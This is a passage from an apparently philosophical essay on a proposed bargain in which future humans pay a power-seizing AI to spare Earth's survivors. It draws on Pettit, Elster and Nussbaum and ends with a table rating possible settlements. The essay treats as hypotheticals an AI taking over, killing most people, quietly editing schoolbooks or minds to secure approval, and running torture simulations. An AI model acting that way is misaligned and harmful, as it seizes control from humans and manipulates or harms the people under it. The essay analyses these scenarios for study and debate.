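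An AI that spares people but could change its mind is in the same position as the kind master. Pettit's account is harder to apply once the AI has irrevocably changed its own code. If the change works, the AI can no longer kill people even if it would gain by doing so, whereas the kind master still has his power and only chooses not to use it.

But Matolcsi's terms let the AI decide which technologies are dangerous and how much intervention is necessary, so a physicist who wants to build a very large computer effectively needs its permission. The guarantee that the AI can never harm her doesn't stop it from taking the computer apart.

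The AI could give up this discretion too by adopting a mechanical rule, such as destroying every computer above a fixed size. Pettit doesn't count natural obstacles as domination, and a rule that nobody could bend might come to seem like a natural limit, such as the speed of light. The comparison isn't perfect, because the AI chose its rule for its own benefit. A fixed rule could also become absurd if, in ten thousand years, an ordinary hospital needed a computer above the limit and the AI had to destroy it.

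Pettit cares most about who controls the interference. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines someone who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend interferes by keeping the key but doesn't dominate the drinker, who can get it back by waiting a day. People on a reserve could have the AI guard them against dangerous technology on similar terms if they could end the arrangement. They can't end a billion-year commitment, because the code change that stops the AI from breaking its promise also prevents them from dismissing it.

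Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, both contributors to *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), argue against Pettit that the power to interfere takes away little freedom if it is very unlikely to be used. If the AI's promise had a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, with the same risk of failure every year, the chance of its failing during an 80-year life would be less than one in a hundred million. Few people today are that safe from their own governments. On this view, the inhabitants of a well-protected reserve could have a great deal of freedom, although the AI's ban on some technologies would still count as a restriction.

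The payers could probably secure the inhabitants a good deal of control over their own affairs without making them the AI's equals. The commenter TsviBT points out that some concessions matter enormously to humans and hardly at all to an AI, and gives the example of an AI that runs simulations that torture people but could get almost the same information without the suffering. The AI would also lose little by publishing its rules, explaining each intervention, and letting the inhabitants decide how to carry out a restriction that it considers necessary. It would risk much more by letting them build a rival, which they might use to take back the galaxies.

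### Whether their approval could be trusted

Suppose that a thousand years after the takeover, almost everyone on the reserve is happy with it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason not to take this at face value. In the title's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. People stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes this from deliberately learning to live within one's limits, which is compatible with being free, and from manipulation, in which somebody else shapes people's wants for a purpose.

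People on a reserve could all tell a pollster that they were content, but for different reasons. One might have thought carefully about losing the galaxies and accepted it. Her neighbour might never think about space because nobody goes there. Their grandchildren might have learned from schoolbooks, which the AI had quietly edited, that nobody ever wanted to leave the Earth.

Elster suggests a way to tell some of these cases apart. Preferences formed through experience tend to last when people's options change, while adaptive ones tend to switch back. The payers could test this in a simulated reserve by offering the inhabitants ships and a few nearby stars. The inhabitants' earlier contentment would count for less if people who had shown no interest in space rushed to leave, and for more if they turned down the offer. An AI in base reality could only guess the result of such a test unless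 it was willing to let people go.

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes real cases of adaptation in India. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who had been severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme made them aware that they could expect better. Nussbaum concludes that satisfaction can't be the only measure of how people are doing. She lists things that everyone should be able to do, including living in good health, planning their own lives and taking part in political decisions.

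A tiny group of captive survivors would fail on much of that list, even if they were cheerful. An intact Earth could do well on most of it, though its inhabitants would have no vote on the decisions that limited them most.

This kind of suspicion can go too far. Everyone's wants adjust to what is possible, and hardly anybody today grieves that they can't visit the Andromeda galaxy. Payers who own billions of galaxies might assume that anyone happy with one planet had been brainwashed, which the inhabitants could reasonably find insulting. A better test would look at how the inhabitants became content, including whether they could learn the truth about the takeover and hear from people who hated it.

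An AI has more reason to tamper with people's opinions if its reward depends on them. Matolcsi's basic reward of ten planets doesn't depend on what people think, so an AI that wants only those planets gains nothing by winning approval, except perhaps a quieter population. The extra ten planets for improvements do depend on people's opinions, and an AI that wanted to make an unpopular change could earn them by changing the inhabitants' minds first. Increasing the reward for approval could therefore make the approval less genuine, unless those giving the reward also examined how the AI had obtained it.

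Matolcsi comes close to this problem when he notes that it might be hard to make all the simulated humans grateful for their lives while preserving their free will. The payers could make everyone grateful by editing their minds, but that gratitude wouldn't show whether the harm had been worth it. The same goes for uploads on the victorious AI's computers, because the AI could change their opinions directly.

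### What the payers would think later

The humans offering the trade have to approve of both how the AI treats people and what they themselves gave up in exchange. A total utilitarian objects to what they gave up. The original trade can benefit both sides only if *S*, the number of planets these humans would give up to save the people at equal measure, is greater than *c*, the number the AI gives up by sparing them. The humans offering the trade could fill a planet at home with lives at least as good as those on the reserve, so for a utilitarian *S* is at most about one. An AI that values every planet equally gives up at least the Earth, so *c* is at least one, and a month's delay raises it to about 25 billion. No offer therefore satisfies both sides, however often alignment succeeds.

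The objection doesn't apply to every bargain. Matolcsi points out that an AI might want to fill the universe with something horrible, such as suffering minds. Utilitarians could then have good reason to give the AI a lot in return for leaving out the worst of these things. They would also welcome the return of a whole universe from an AI that wanted only to survive. But they would accept these bargains to reduce suffering or create more good lives, and the people on the reserve would barely affect their decision.

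Matolcsi describes his own ethics as a parliament of moral views. The utilitarian members aren't interested in saving the Earth, but the common-sense members want it very much. The result depends on the parliament's rules. Suppose the common-sense members hold 1% of the seats. If each faction controls its own share of the resources, they can put a ten-millionth of the total toward saving the Earth by using a hundred-thousandth of their share, but they get nothing if a majority decides how to use all the resources.

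The same is true of a society of payers. Matolcsi estimates that if people now living divided the universe equally, 80 of them could cover a year's delay at his ceiling, though this doesn't allow for a margin or for alignment often failing. He takes Soares to expect that people will eventually converge on the same values, and replies that a future without even a tiny faction of dissenters wouldn't sound very glorious to him. If he is right that disagreement will last, the trade would go ahead even if most payers came to regret it, but nobody will pay if reflection leads everyone to total utilitarianism.

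In TsviBT's bleaker picture, most of humanity is dead, some of it has a "meager existence on a caged Earth", and the rest are custodians of a vast array of AIs. He later withdrew the calculation behind this picture, which had greatly understated how many Earths the custodians could save. His description of the custodians also seems exaggerated, since at Matolcsi's figure they would hand over only 2,000 of their 20 billion galaxies. Some might still dislike rewarding AIs for seizing power from humans and then behaving decently.

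Matolcsi fears he will lose interest in the trade once he is safe, partly because he might think it over and decide that he is a total utilitarian after all. Wei Dai allows that people might honor the bargain because they think they may owe something to their former selves, but he doubts that future people will see it that way. Even if they could be bound to the bargain, it would still be unclear whether to trust their judgment from before or after they were safe.

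Matolcsi treats his later self inconsistently. He trusts that self to judge which improvements the AI should make, but not whether saving the Earth was worth ten planets. His rule of deferring to the people of 2024 partly resolves this inconsistency, but it also means that reflection counts only when it agrees with what he already thinks.

The earlier self could defend himself with Elster's argument. A person who has been safe for a million years may have stopped caring about the people who weren't, without finding a good reason to stop. His indifference would then be as much a product of his circumstances as the contentment of people on a reserve. But fear can distort the earlier self's judgement too, and the later self will know far more about the universe and its inhabitants.

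He could also refuse to follow the argument. Another commenter, Yair Halberstadt, quotes the writer Scott Alexander as saying that if a clever proof showed that his moral principles required something terrible, he would not do it and would find other principles. Halberstadt uses this to suggest that an AI might ignore the simulation argument however good it looked. Payers could likewise ignore the proof that they should let the Earth die.

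### Rating the settlements

The ratings below are judgements based on these arguments, and another reader could reasonably rate several outcomes differently. They assume that the AI tells people the truth and doesn't alter their opinions. "Divided" mostly reflects disagreement about whether a scan or copy preserves the person. The last column assumes that whoever gives up resources for the bargain cares about saving existing people, since a total utilitarian would normally refuse to give up resources for any settlement in the AI's branch.

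| Settlement | Would people accept it over death? | Would those living under it approve once informed? | Would the payers approve on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiny captive remnant | Some would, if they were among those kept | Probably not | Only as better than extinction |
| Shelters for all survivors | Most would | As an emergency measure, but probably not for good | Yes, if people later got somewhere better to live |
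| An intact Earth | Nearly all would | Many would approve of their lives, fewer of having no say over the AI | Probably |
| Eventual control of the solar system | Nearly all would | Probably most | Yes, if it took little more than saving the Earth |
| Scans in storage | Only in the hope of revival | There is nobody to ask | No, unless revival had a firm date |
| Uploads run by the AI | Divided | Perhaps, if the AI could never edit or erase them | Divided, and Matolcsi would pay a fifth as much as for living people |
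| Bodies rebuilt from scans on a new planet | Divided | Much as on an intact Earth | Divided |
| A rescue simulation run by the payers | Divided, and many would see no rescue in it | Probably, if they lived freely among the payers | Divided, since the originals still die |
| Minds sold to other civilisations | A gamble on who buys them | Anything from gratitude to horror, depending on the buyer | Probably not, unless they could choose the buyers |
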